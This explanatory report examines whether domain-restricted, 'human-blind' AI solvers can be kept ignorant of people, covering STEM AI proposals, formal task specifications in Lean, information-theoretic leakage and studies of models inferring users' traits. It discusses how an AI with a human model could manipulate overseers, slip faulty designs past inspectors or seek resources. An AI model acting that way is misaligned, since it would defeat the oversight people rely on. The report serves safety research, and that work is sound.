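# The human interface problem for domain-restricted AI

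## What a domain-restricted AI is, and how people still have to deal with it

A domain-restricted AI is a system whose makers confine it, in training and in use, to a technical field such as mathematics, physics or protein structure. Some AI safety researchers hope that such a system could become very powerful at technical work while learning almost nothing about people. The main obstacle is the human interface problem. People still have to give the system tasks, correct it and read its answers, and each of these contacts can give it the knowledge of people that its makers wanted to keep out.

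An AI system built for a narrow task may still know a lot about people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes narrow training as one way to make AI agents safer. Developers train the system on a limited dataset for one task, or distil it from a general model (train it to copy that model), and they can also limit its actions. Self-driving cars are one of the paper's examples, but a self-driving car has to predict what pedestrians will do, and a system that copies a general model may also copy some of its knowledge of people. Researchers who favour human-blind systems ask for a stricter limit, a technical system without a human model. A human model is knowledge inside the system that lets it predict what people think, want, approve or do. A human-blind solver is a problem-solving system with no human model, or as little of one as its makers can manage.

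People want domain-restricted AI mostly because they worry about manipulation. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, point out that a system with a good psychological model of its overseers could work out which mistakes they tend to make and which loopholes they overlook. They think a system that models people accurately is very close, in the space of possible designs, to one that manipulates them. Human models also make bugs more dangerous. Suppose one programming error turns a modest task into the unlimited pursuit of some objective, and a second flips the sign, so that the system pursues the opposite. This would be bad even if the objective concerned puzzles, but far worse if it concerned what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that human approval is better evidence of a good answer when the system has not learned what people approve of. They don't claim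 these arguments are conclusive, and ask only for more work on systems without human models alongside the usual kind.

A year later, Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) turned the same worry into a training recipe called STEM AI. Developers train a model purely on abstract science, engineering or mathematics problems, and use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a neural network computes, to make sure its reasoning stays within those subjects. The hope is that the model could solve hard technical problems but be much less able to trick anyone.

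Hubinger has several doubts about STEM AI. A model that represents only its sandbox could still build other models that represent the world outside it. At the limit of capability, the best STEM AIs would probably still have goals that conflict with people's, so the inspection has to work. Solving problems like protein folding or nanotechnology might bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, but a STEM AI could not help with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want, because that work requires thinking about people. It might even make things worse by improving the technology for building AI without improving the understanding of how to make it safe.

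An older version of the idea is less strict. Arbital, a reference site that covered AI alignment, describes a "behaviorist genie", an AI that understands material objects and technology but models minds only within an approved class of simple models. One item on its list of requirements bears directly on the interface. The designers would need a reliable way to tell every time the AI tries to model a human, and this includes modelling anything that humans have partly affected. That is a lot of things. Every task that a person writes down is one of them. (Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on the page that the whole idea was too unlikely to matter to deserve attention before more urgent problems ran out.)

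### The argument that some knowledge of people gets in

The interface is every channel between people and the system. There are three, which carry tasks in, feedback in and answers out. Feedback can be a score, a correction or a choice between two candidate answers. Answers can pose a risk even though they travel outward, because people's reactions to them go back into the system. People keep some answers, discard others or ask again in different words, and the system receives these reactions as feedback or as the next task.

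The problem can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Useful tasks come from human purposes.
2. Somebody has to convey the task to the system.
3. Conveying a task carries information about the people who convey it.
4. Such information can build up into a human model.

If all four hold, nobody can keep a useful restricted system wholly ignorant of people.

An engineer might ask for an enzyme that breaks down a certain plastic at 30 degrees, below a certain cost. The request doesn't mention people, but it suggests that somebody makes this plastic in quantity, wants to be rid of it, works near room temperature and has a budget. Kumar and Garrabrant make the same point with a transit system for a new city, which is designed for human passengers and seems hard to specify without modelling people at all. They extend the point to very abstract tasks, since even puzzles contain information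 about their designers, especially if the designers chose them to stand in for problems that people care about.

The first two premises are hard to deny. A task is useful only if it is useful to somebody, and a system cannot work on a task that never reaches it. The third is plausible for the reasons just given, at least if "information" can mean a very small amount. The argument depends most on the fourth, which has the least support. Kumar and Garrabrant claim that tasks leak a little information about their origins. They do not show that this information adds up to anything an AI could use against its overseers, and it is open to dispute whether information about a task is knowledge of people. Without the fourth premise, the argument establishes only that the AI receives some information about people, which is far less than knowing how to fool an auditor. The premise is also only that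 information *can* build up, so the argument gives a reason to expect a risk, but the size of that risk depends on how much information passes through the interface and what it is about.

Information is measured in bits. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credits the word to J. W. Tukey and gives the example of a teletype machine with 32 symbols. Each symbol carries five bits because 32 is two to the fifth power. By the same arithmetic, a user who picks one task out of a million equally likely ones conveys about 20 bits, and a yes-or-no verdict on an answer conveys at most one.

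Bits measure how much information a system receives, but there is no comparable unit for what the information is about. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem of communication. Picking out one integral from a list of a million takes about twenty bits, and so does picking out one resident of a city of a million. A count of bits can therefore put an upper limit on how much a system learns through a channel, but it cannot be used to tell whether the system learned mathematics or psychology.

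### Ways around the argument

Kumar and Garrabrant say that a defender of human-blind systems must show how useful tasks can be turned into "well-specified, human-independent tasks", either by people alone or by systems that do not model people. A mathematician can do this by writing out an exact statement by hand and giving the solver only that statement, without its purpose. It is much harder to picture a program without human models doing the rewriting. Explicit specifications usually leave out things that people care about, and Kumar and Garrabrant find it hard to see how a machine could fill the gaps in a vague request without modelling the person who made it.

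Taken literally, their wording also excludes a compromise that uses two systems. A translator that knows a great deal about people could turn a request in ordinary language into an exact statement, and a separate, more powerful solver with no model of humans would receive only that statement. The translator would still model humans, so whether this counts as success depends on which system one considers dangerous.

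The possible interfaces address different parts of the argument. Ordinary language addresses almost none of it, because a system needs a good idea of what people usually mean to follow a request in English. A system that takes only structured data, such as a protein's amino acid sequence, avoids the need to convey a task. Its builders fix the task during training, and later users supply only data. A formal specification states the task in a language with exact rules, so that a program can check whether an answer meets it. This is meant to counter the claim that conveying a task reveals the people behind it, since the specification defines what counts as an answer and omits why anyone wants one. A translator between the user and the solver has the same aim, but it works only if the hints in the original request don't reach the solver.

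Similarly, people can limit their feedback to judging the system's answers, without commenting on how it reached them, which reveals less about how people think. Operators could also limit how much information the system accumulates by capping the number of queries or erasing what it retains between them.

The remaining issue is that tasks originate in human purposes, and no interface does much about that. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that comes closest to being an exception, an "AlphaMath" that learns only from the axioms and inference rules of ZFC, the standard version of set theory on which most mathematics rests. Such a system could in principle produce theorems forever without human input, but nearly all of them would be of no interest. Someone would still have to decide which ones were worth having, and that decision would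 depend on human purposes.

### What an exact statement looks like

A formal language has exact rules for which strings of symbols count as statements and which statements follow from others. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in such a language. Lean is the proof assistant most relevant to this report. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that a proof in Lean is a data structure, the "proof term", that encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. People rarely write this term directly. They build it by applying tactics, small programs that each move the proof forward by a step. Lean's reference manual describes a minimal kernel, the core of the program, that only checks these terms. A bug in a tactic therefore cannot get a false proof accepted, because the kernel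 checks the finished term regardless of how it was produced.

The kernel can grade a human-blind solver's answers without any person giving an opinion, so one of the two inward channels could in principle run without a human.

The task itself can be very short. Mathlib's *Infinitude of the primes*, a page from the documentation of Lean's shared library of mathematics, contains Euclid's theorem in this form:

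```
theorem Nat.exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ (p : ℕ), n ≤ p ∧ Prime p
```

The part before the second colon names the theorem and introduces n as any natural number. The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∧ means "and". The full line means that for every natural number n, there exists a natural number p such that n is at most p and p is prime. In other words, however far one counts, there is a prime at that point or further on.

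A theorem stated in Lean probably reveals as little about its writer as any message could, but it still reveals a tiny amount. ZIB's *Infinitude of Primes* (2024), a post from a Berlin research institute, lists five ways to write the theorem in Lean. One requires a prime strictly greater than n, so for n = 7 it needs 11 or a later prime, while the library's version accepts 7 itself. Another doesn't mention size and says that every finite set of natural numbers leaves out some prime. The post includes a Lean proof that all five are equivalent. Mathematicians switch between such versions without noticing, but in Lean the writer must commit to one, and ZIB's writers choose whichever is closest to the proof they have in mind. If the five were equally likely, the choice would carry about 2.3 bits of information. Because the versions are equivalent, that information concerns the writer's habits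 or plans and adds nothing to what the theorem states about primes.

### Evidence from systems that already know people

Most of the evidence about these interfaces comes from systems that are not human-blind. General-purpose models are the clearest case. According to *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI*, they learn mathematics from web documents, textbooks, lecture notes, solutions to problem sets and research papers, all written by people for other people.

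AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues built, looks much closer to the ideal. While it works on a proof, its network receives the current state of the Lean prover and returns tactics, and Lean's kernel checks the result. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one of the hardest in the competition. Its training, however, relied on human writing. The developers first trained the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then tuned it on some 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. For the main stage of training, a model based on Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, translated about a million problems in ordinary language into around 80 million formal ones.

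So AlphaProof bears on human-blind solvers only by analogy, and the analogy is better for some questions than for others. Writing an exact statement in Lean should take a person about the same effort whether or not the solver was trained on internet text. AlphaProof's results also show that a formal channel can carry very hard problems, but not that a solver could have reached this level without human text. They are even weaker evidence about leakage, because if someone found a model of humans inside AlphaProof, it would be very hard to tell whether it came from the formal tasks or from the 300 billion tokens of human text.

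Hubert and colleagues did not need faithful translations to train AlphaProof, because a garbled translation is still a valid formal statement that the system can try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof therefore learned partly from mathematics that nobody had meant to ask about. This is a hopeful sign because it makes the training tasks less dependent on human purposes, even though the original million problems came from people.

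## When information about a task becomes knowledge of people

The argument that some knowledge of people always gets in was weakest at its last step, where information about tasks builds up into a human model. That step is hard to judge partly because "information about people" can mean at least four things, and a task can come with one of them and not the rest:

1. A trace of human origin. Some feature of the task is the way it is because of people.
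2. Extractable information. A reader who knew enough could work out something about people from the task.
3. A human model. The system has actually worked it out, and can predict people better as a result.
4. The ability to use that model on someone, for instance to get a bad design past an inspector.

*Thoughts on Human Models* claims, in a short passage headed "Implicit Human Models", that even a task that seems to have nothing to do with people reveals something about the human motives behind it. This is very hard to dispute as a claim about what information could be extracted from the task. The heading suggests the stronger claim that a system working on such tasks would end up with a human model, but the passage gives no argument for that. It cites work by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and colleagues on using the information about human preferences that is latent in the world.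 People arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, so a path worn across a lawn is evidence of where they wanted to go. But to infer preferences from the path, a program has to start by assuming that somebody walked there on purpose, and a human-blind solver doesn't have that assumption.

Extractable information can be given a number. The mutual information between a task X and some fact P about people is

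I(P; X) = H(P) − H(P | X)

where H(P) is the uncertainty about P, in bits, before anyone sees the task, and H(P | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a question about the designers has eight equally likely answers, and the task always rules out all but two. The uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1, so the mutual information is 2 bits. By a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, no amount of cleverness can get more than those 2 bits about P out of the task alone. A solver may well get less, because the calculation assumes a reader who already knows how tasks and people go together.

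Kumar and Garrabrant also use mutual information, but they apply it to what the system knows rather than what it receives. They want little mutual information between an AI's knowledge and human preferences. In a later conversation, transcribed in Bensinger (2021), *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a listener named Donald Hobson objected that mutual information is too low a bar for modeling people, since a system that understands gravity already knows something relevant to how people walk. Garrabrant answered that he had not meant it as the test for whether a system models people. He thought the right concept, something like "logical mutual information", had yet to be invented. Hobson preferred to count only the information that remains after taking physics and other background facts as given. That seems closer to what people worry about, though nobody in the conversation said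 how to measure it in a real system.

*Thoughts on Human Models* treats having a human model as a yes-or-no choice that designers should probably make early, on the grounds that one should model people very well or not at all. Shah preferred a scale from 0 to 10. A scale fits the cases better, but it still leaves out what the model is about. A reader of the transcript imagined an AI that copes well with one human culture but understands another poorly, which a single number would not describe.

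### A protein, a hand tool and a chess problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, so a chain of 300 contains at most about 1,300 bits of information (300 times the base-2 logarithm of 20). In a natural protein, nearly all of this comes from evolution, and the main trace of people is that somebody chose to ask about this protein. Sometimes the sequence also contains a trace. Biochemists often add six copies of the amino acid histidine to one end of a protein, because this tag sticks to nickel and makes the protein easy to purify. Anyone who knows laboratory practice can infer from the tag that somebody planned to purify the protein. A system trained only on sequences might learn only that runs of six histidines appear at the ends of chains. Strictly speaking, it can then predict one thing that biochemists do, but without representing it as something people do,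 and it is hard to see how it could use this to fool anyone.

Human haemoglobin is a slightly different case, since its sequence is information about humans in the most literal sense. It is information about their bodies, however, and a human model concerns what people think and do. (A system that knows a lot about human proteins might still help someone make a poison. Keeping it ignorant of minds does nothing about that.)

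The dimensions of a hand tool contain information about human bodies. A good engineer who had never seen a person could guess at the size of whatever grips a handle 35 millimetres thick and 120 millimetres long. If the tool is a power saw that runs only while the user holds down a second button, the drawing also contains extractable information about human error, because the button is there to guard against people pressing the trigger by accident.

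Whether a solver needs that information depends on the task it is given. If the task is to make the saw lighter while keeping every listed part, the solver can treat the second button as a piece of plastic with a certain mass. If the task is to make the saw in the same drawing safer, the solver has to know how people slip, and somebody will have to supply a human model or let the solver form one. This fits Shah's main claim in Bensinger's transcript, that the amount of human modelling depends mostly on what people are trying to get the system to do.

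The chess problem is the most worrying of these cases. A composer who wants to make a problem hard for people might pick a position where the winning move is a quiet retreat, because solvers tend to look at checks and captures first. The correct answer follows from the rules of chess, so a solver with unlimited computing power would gain nothing by knowing about people, but real solvers have limited computing power and can use the composer's habits as a shortcut. A system trained on thousands of such problems would probably learn to try quiet moves early. It would then have learned something about which moves people overlook, even though nobody had told it about people.

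To find out whether that is a human model, one could give the system ordinary games and have it predict which good moves the players will miss. If it predicts these better than a system trained on random positions, it has a human model, although a very narrow one. Otherwise, it has only learned a habit that suits one collection of puzzles. A human model here would be troubling because knowledge of what a human checker overlooks is exactly what Kumar and Garrabrant worry about. But knowing that players overlook quiet chess moves is unlikely to help anyone get a faulty bridge past an inspector, and developers who want to avoid even this much can train on random positions.

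### Why a human model might be the place to draw the line

A system can model people without being able to use the model on them. A commenter on *Thoughts on Human Models* gave the example of a police data scientist who fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, to predict which crimes detectives will solve. The formula captures something about how criminals and detectives behave, but it has no goals and makes no plans, so it would be silly to warn the data scientist that it is close to a machine for committing the perfect crime.

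That is true of logistic regression, but the systems at issue here search through many possible designs or plans. A good prediction of what the inspector will accept can guide what they propose.

In Bensinger's transcript, Garrabrant also gives a better argument for treating the two together than the one in the original post. He worries mainly that someone examining a system's internals could not tell whether it was modeling people or manipulating them, and less that a system that models people would suddenly start manipulating them. An inspector might be able to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people, but telling whether a system is thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them looks much harder. So it makes sense to forbid human models altogether, even if most of them would be harmless, because people might be able to enforce that rule. Shah was much more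 optimistic about inspection, but he agreed that it gets harder as the permitted task gets closer to manipulation.

Forbidding human models would not rule out every attack. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that an AI which reasons about agents in general, without knowing that humans exist, might still attack whoever is running it. Garrabrant found general reasoning about agents scary, though less so than reasoning about people, and he did not know whether a very powerful problem-solver could do without it. Shah also worried that a system far beyond human ability, if it had goals, might seek more resources and so have a reason to study the outside world, where it would quickly learn about people. It would then acquire a human model even if its tasks had revealed nothing about them. For systems only somewhat smarter than people, Shah mostly accepted that ignorance of humans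 would make them safer.

### The bits objection

Shah had made a more basic objection in a comment under the original post, and in the 2021 conversation he said he stood by his comments there. People want very few of the behaviours an AI system could have, so the system needs information about what they want to pick those out. If there are a million equally likely behaviours and people want one, it needs about 20 bits, the same as for picking one task out of a million. Real systems have far more options. One that makes a hundred yes-or-no decisions has two to the hundredth power possible behaviours, and picking out one takes 100 bits.

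Shah infers that the most useful systems will be those that get the most bits of information about what people want and interpret them correctly. But a system with a good idea of what people want understands people very well, so it can model them, perhaps only implicitly. Developers who want to avoid human models must therefore give their systems fewer bits and accept that they will be less useful. He compares Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as it was in 2019, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

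Interpreting information correctly matters as much as how much of it a system has. A general preference for plans with few side effects provides only a few bits of information, and Shah worries that a system would treat it as a complete guide to what to do, and so never do anything.

The arithmetic is correct, but the system needs 20 bits only if exactly one behaviour in a million is acceptable. Usually many are. If a thousand are acceptable, the system needs only about 10 bits to find one.

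A bigger problem is that most of the bits that pick out a behaviour need not come from people. Garrabrant gives a program that plays Go as an example of an AI without human models. A complete strategy for Go names a move in every position, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so picking out one strategy takes more than 10¹⁷⁰ bits. People supply perhaps a page of rules and the instruction to win, and a program can get the rest by playing against itself. Shah could reply that he meant only the bits that pick out the goal. But then a task with a clear goal needs few bits, however hard the task is, and the link between usefulness and knowledge of people is much looser than his argument requires.

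Suppose a client orders a bridge and picks its maximum load from 1,024 equally likely values. That choice carries 10 bits, which record something a person wants. How much more extractable information about people the bits contain depends on what the solver already knows. If the figure is 40 tonnes, a European road engineer would recognise the usual limit for heavy lorries on international routes in the EU, and could infer a fair amount about who will use the bridge. A solver that knows only mechanics just has a force to put into its equations. It seems odd to call these bits information about people when the solver uses them only to work out the thickness of a beam.

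The step from correct interpretation to understanding people fails in simple cases too. A thermostat with 32 settings receives five bits about what the household wants whenever somebody turns the dial. It responds correctly every time and understands nobody. The engineer who connected the dial to the boiler did the interpreting in advance. (A system that saw thousands of requests might start to gain something from predicting the next one, which a single setting of the dial gives it no reason to do.)

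The objection is much stronger when nobody can do the interpreting in advance. A commenter on the original post noted that Kumar and Garrabrant's transit system is an unusually convenient example, because much of what makes transit good can be described in terms of reliability and travel time, without mentioning anyone's opinion. Human values in general have no comparably short description. An AI asked to make a city pleasant to live in would need many bits of information about its residents, and it is hard to imagine the AI using that information well without a human model.

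It might even need more than the residents' behaviour could provide. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* claims that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their full policy, the rule for what they do in every situation. Someone who keeps losing at chess could be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose, and their moves alone don't show which. An AI learning preferences from behaviour therefore needs extra assumptions about how the two are connected. This makes it harder to learn what people want by accident than Shah's argument suggests. It gives little reassurance about manipulation, because a manipulator only has to predict what people will do, and a full policy is enough for that.

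Shah allowed that tools with formal specifications might be useful without understanding people, though he expected a ceiling on how useful they could be. In Bensinger's transcript he says that AI can almost certainly do some superhuman scientific work without information from humans, and gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He would bet against training a good general scientific reasoner this way, because learning to reason from humans is so much easier. He also favours steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He traces his disagreement with Garrabrant mainly to how optimistic each of them is about AI safety in general. The two narrow this down largely to whether people can oversee what a system is doing, which can't be settled by counting bits of information.

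### Quantum field theory as a standard of purity

Another commenter on *Thoughts on Human Models* went further than Shah and argued that nobody can avoid modelling people at least implicitly, because any practical set of concepts is a human one. The commenter's only possible exception was quantum field theory, which describes elementary particles and the forces between them.

The commenter's example was the attempt to measure an AI's side effects without referring to human values. A robot that crosses a room moves air molecules, and a sensible measure has to ignore this but still count a broken vase. It must therefore treat many different physical states as one, which physicists call coarse-graining. The commenter argued that researchers in practice use what people value to decide which states to group together, and that if they really wanted to keep human values out, they would be working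 on things like quantum entanglement.

Someone replied in the same thread that people want to avoid human models because of particular hazards, such as manipulation, and not for the sake of purity. On this view, if a definition of "human-independent" implies that only fundamental physics is safe, the definition is wrong, and a better one should start from those hazards.

This reply seems right. The concept of a vase carries a trace of its human origin, and a reader who knew enough could infer from it that somebody keeps flowers indoors. But the concept does not enable an AI to predict whether an inspector will notice a crack in a dam. The quantum field theory standard is a test for such traces, which nearly everything has, but the danger comes from models of humans and what a system can do with them.

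Partial ignorance of people is also useful when the aim is to prevent particular hazards. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* considers an AI that could learn either to answer questions honestly or to predict what a human would say. It proposes withholding enough information about people, or about the training process, that honest answers become easier to learn than predictions. The AI can still know something about people, as long as predicting what they would say is harder for it than reporting the truth. This is a much lower standard than complete ignorance, but nobody has shown how to meet it.

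The commenter still saw a use for the benchmark, because even if no useful system can meet it, comparing a design with it can show where the design relies on assumptions about people. The choice of which states to lump together also gives a system a chance to exploit the gap between a measure and what its designers meant by it. The commenter warned developers who try to minimise human modelling that competitive systems may need some of it, and that if they push hard to reduce the total, what remains may be mostly implicit and hard to understand. That would be a particular problem for Garrabrant's plan, because an inspector who has to keep human models out needs to be able to recognise them.

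## Giving tasks in ordinary language

The easiest way for a person to give a machine a task is to describe it in their own language. Using ordinary language can give the machine knowledge of people in two ways. First, the text of the request reveals something about its writer. Second, the machine must be able to read the request, and current systems learn to do this from enormous amounts of human writing. Researchers have often measured what the text reveals, because it threatens privacy, but for a human-blind solver the ability to read requests matters more.

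### What the words leave out

Suppose somebody writes, "Design a light bracket that will not fail." Before acting on this, a reader has to settle a number of things:

- Whether "light" means low in weight. A light bracket could also be a bracket that holds a lamp.
- How many grams count as light, and how much it is worth paying to save one.
- What the bracket has to hold, and for how many years.
- What counts as failing. The bracket could snap, sag, rust or work loose from the wall.
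- How small a chance of failure is acceptable, since no real bracket has none.
- Which materials and machines the workshop has.
- What nobody would think to mention. The edges shouldn't cut whoever fits the bracket, and "no bracket" is not an acceptable design, even though it weighs nothing and can't break.

A handbook could settle some of this. For instance, airworthiness rules for large aircraft normally require parts to withstand 1.5 times the highest load designers expect in service. That number reflects how much risk people have decided to accept, but a system can use it without having that information.

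Other gaps are really questions about what people will do. If the bracket is a flat plate that sticks out from a wall and carries a load at its free end, the greatest stress in it is

σ = 6FL / (bt²)

where F is the load, L the length, b the width and t the thickness. To keep the stress the same, the thickness has to grow with the square root of the load. A five-kilogram lamp pulls down with about 50 newtons, and an 80-kilogram person standing on the bracket pushes down with about 800. That is 16 times the load, so the plate has to be four times as thick and four times as heavy. The right weight for the bracket therefore depends mostly on whether somebody will one day use it as a step, and mechanics can't answer that.

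### How readers fill the gaps

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how people work out what a speaker means from what they say. He assumed that conversation is usually cooperative to some degree, so a hearer can assume that the speaker is trying to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Paul Grice* gives the example "Could you close the door?", which has the form of a question, but people respond by closing the door. Grice called what the hearer works out in this way a conversational implicature. In one of his own examples, a driver says they are out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage around the corner. The driver can conclude that, as far as the passer-by knows, the garage is open and has petrol, because otherwise the remark would not help.

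A course handout, *Grice on Implicature*, defines implicature by three conditions. A speaker who says p implicates q if the hearer can presume that the speaker is cooperating, if maintaining that presumption requires supposing that the speaker thinks q, and if the speaker thinks that both sides know the hearer can work this out.

The bracket request is a good example. Every client wants a bracket that won't fail, so the words "that will not fail" seem unnecessary. To keep assuming that the client is being cooperative, the engineer has to suppose that the client thinks failure would be unusually serious here, perhaps because the last bracket broke. The client also expects the engineer to notice this. The engineer is therefore reasoning about what the client thinks, and about what the client thinks the engineer can work out, and any system that did the same would have a human model.

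A system may be able to skip these steps, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on implicature lists several problems for Grice's principles, including that they predict implicatures that don't exist and that speakers often have goals besides cooperation. It also describes an alternative that explains implicatures in the same ways as other intentional actions and conventions, and notes that some become idioms over time. "Could you" has practically become a polite command, and a program can store that as a rule without inferring what the speaker wants. This works for common phrases, but there is no convention for what "will not fail" implies about the load on a particular bracket.

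*Thoughts on Human Models* refers to the difficulty of automating this step as "Do What I Mean". The phrase comes from a feature that Warren Teitelman built for the Lisp programming language in the 1960s, which guessed what a user had meant to type. Critics complained that it corrected only the mistakes Teitelman tended to make, and called it "Do What Teitelman Means". The feature therefore contained a small model of one person's errors, even though it only corrected typing.

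Kumar and Garrabrant mean the much harder job of filling the gaps in a vague request, which they doubt a machine can do without modelling people. AI researchers have made this job bigger by moving towards indirect specifications, which leave the machine to figure out more of what to do.

The machine could also ask the user for missing details. A system limited to mechanics can calculate that the design is very sensitive to the load and ask for a figure. It can do this for every quantity in its equations, but it would never ask about cut fingers, because its equations don't cover injuries. Answering a questionnaire long enough to cover everything would amount to writing a specification. So the argument seems right for things that people will use. It is weaker for mathematics, where a request to prove that there are infinitely many primes leaves very little to guess.

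### What a request reveals about its writer

Modern experiments on what text reveals about its writer start with *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 520 public Reddit profiles, with about 11 comments each, and labelled them by hand for eight traits such as age, location and income. Nine language models then guessed the traits from the comments alone. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time overall, with 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age and 71.6% for occupation. After a commercial anonymiser removed place names and other giveaways, accuracy for location fell only to about 55%.

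These numbers probably overstate how much an average text reveals, because the labels were inferred from the profiles and the researchers sampled forums where people were likely to mention such things. The experiment shows that when a text contains clues, a model can pick them up nearly as well as a careful human reader.

In one example, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer was from Melbourne, where drivers are known for this manoeuvre. It could do so only because its training had covered where people make hook turns. A system trained only on traffic flow would have inferred that a vehicle was waiting to turn, but not which city it was in.

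Later work gets similar accuracy from long histories. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on synthetic comments by 269 invented users, and all three got between 86.7% and 88.7% of traits right using GPT-4o. On real Reddit histories, the paper's own method got age and sex right 84.6% of the time. The posts it cited as evidence typically made up only about 3% of a user's history, so a few remarks reveal much more than the rest.

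Models do much worse when they have less text or when people aren't talking about themselves. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave the model Kimi K2.6 thousands of real conversations between people and chatbots and asked it to infer seven traits of the user. It did better than always guessing the most common answer only for gender and English proficiency. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) found that language models could often tell whether two passages from podcast transcripts came from the same speaker, with error rates of 25% to 29% when the passages came from different episodes, compared with 50% for guessing. The models could barely tell whether two speakers were in the same age group, and cutting the text to about 50 words worsened the strongest models' results most.

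*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) used the shortest texts. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 each wrote a few sentences about happiness, and six models had to match the answers to the writers. Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right, but three of the six models were at or near chance. When the models weren't given the three ages to choose from, even the best one guessed the teenager's age to within about three years only a third of the time. Lee chose the answers because they go against stereotype (the teenager's is the most formal), so models would probably do better on typical writing. But the bracket request is a single sentence with nothing personal in it, so these weaker results are a better guide to it than the results from the Reddit profiles.

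*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) provides the closest evidence on technical requests. The study used the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which users described themselves, and had a Llama model guess their demographics from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. It tended to assume that people who asked technical questions were men and that people with technical skill were Westerners, so it classified half of the women as men and placed many Pakistani users in the United States or Britain. It would probably attribute the bracket request to a Western man, regardless of who sent it.

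Some of what looks like information in the text therefore comes from the model. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 212 questions chosen because nothing in them pointed to the writer's gender, race, wealth, education or location. Several of the 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok-4, named a trait nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined to. In the paper's example, a question about what to know before going on a cruise leads a model to describe the writer as a white, urban, well-off, educated woman. Any accuracy in that guess comes from the model's existing associations with people who go on cruises.

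### Why the competence matters more

Very simple programs can find traits in text without understanding English. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) describes basic classifiers that often beat a naive guess at traits such as gender and country from short fragments of Reddit comments. But these classifiers learn from texts already labeled with the writer's trait. The labels supply the knowledge about people, and a human-blind solver would not get them.

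The same caution applies to experiments that look for a writer's traits inside a model. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tested a Qwen model on comments by 300 synthetic authors. A separate program estimated each author's age from a tiny part of the model's internal state, with an average error of 6.56 years, against 11.30 for always guessing the median. So a trace of the writer can stay in the system after it has processed the text, but this doesn't show that the system itself identifies the writer's age. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines an earlier claim that a chatbot builds an internal model of its user. That claim rested on classifiers that predicted users' traits from the chatbot's internal activity. Counts of words and letter sequences predicted the same traits almost as well, so the classifiers' accuracy can't establish whether the chatbot has such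 a model.

A better test is whether the system behaves differently. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), classifiers could detect a gender-associated style of phrasing and, much less reliably, the gender of the name signed at the end of a request. The model's answers changed when the style was changed, but not when the name was. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) cites experiments by Zhong and colleagues in which leading models adapted their behaviour to who they took the user to be and rarely mentioned it. All of these models had learned from human writing, so they could connect a style with a kind of person.

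The amounts of information also differ greatly. In 1951 Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and estimated that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter for a reader who knows the language. At that rate, the bracket request carries about 40 bits in total, across all subjects. AlphaProof's training began with 300 billion tokens of text.

The kind of knowledge a system has about people affects its ability to deceive them more than the amount does. Knowing that an inspector is 45 and lives in Leeds would barely help it get a faulty bracket past them. The knowledge needed to interpret "will not fail" would help much more, because it includes what engineers take for granted and what they don't think to check. A system that can fill in what a request leaves unstated, as people would, is well placed to predict which omissions in an answer they will overlook.

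The text gives a system information about the particular client, which general competence can't provide. The system could use this information to adapt an answer to that person's blind spots, especially after a long series of requests, but only if it already understands people. If developers can close only one of the two routes, they should therefore close the one through general competence.

Cleaning up the requests is therefore the wrong remedy for a system that has learned from human writing, and people aren't good at it anyway. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which traits a language model could infer. The participants did only slightly better than chance, and when they rewrote the texts to hide a trait, they succeeded 28% of the time. Paraphrasing, the most common strategy, worked worst. Making the text more abstract or ambiguous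 worked better, but that is hard to do in an engineering request without removing details the reader needs. If the client leaves out that the bracket is for a school gym, the request reveals less about the client, but the reader no longer has a reason to expect children to hang from it.

### English without learning from people's writing

A program can respond to English without learning it from human writing. Around 1970 Terry Winograd, then at MIT, built SHRDLU, writing its grammar, word meanings and facts about blocks by hand. It took typed English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids, a box and a robot arm. It could find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it in the box. When a user told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were several, it responded that it couldn't tell which one. It also treated a request beginning "Will you please" as a command, an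 implied meaning like that of the question about the door.

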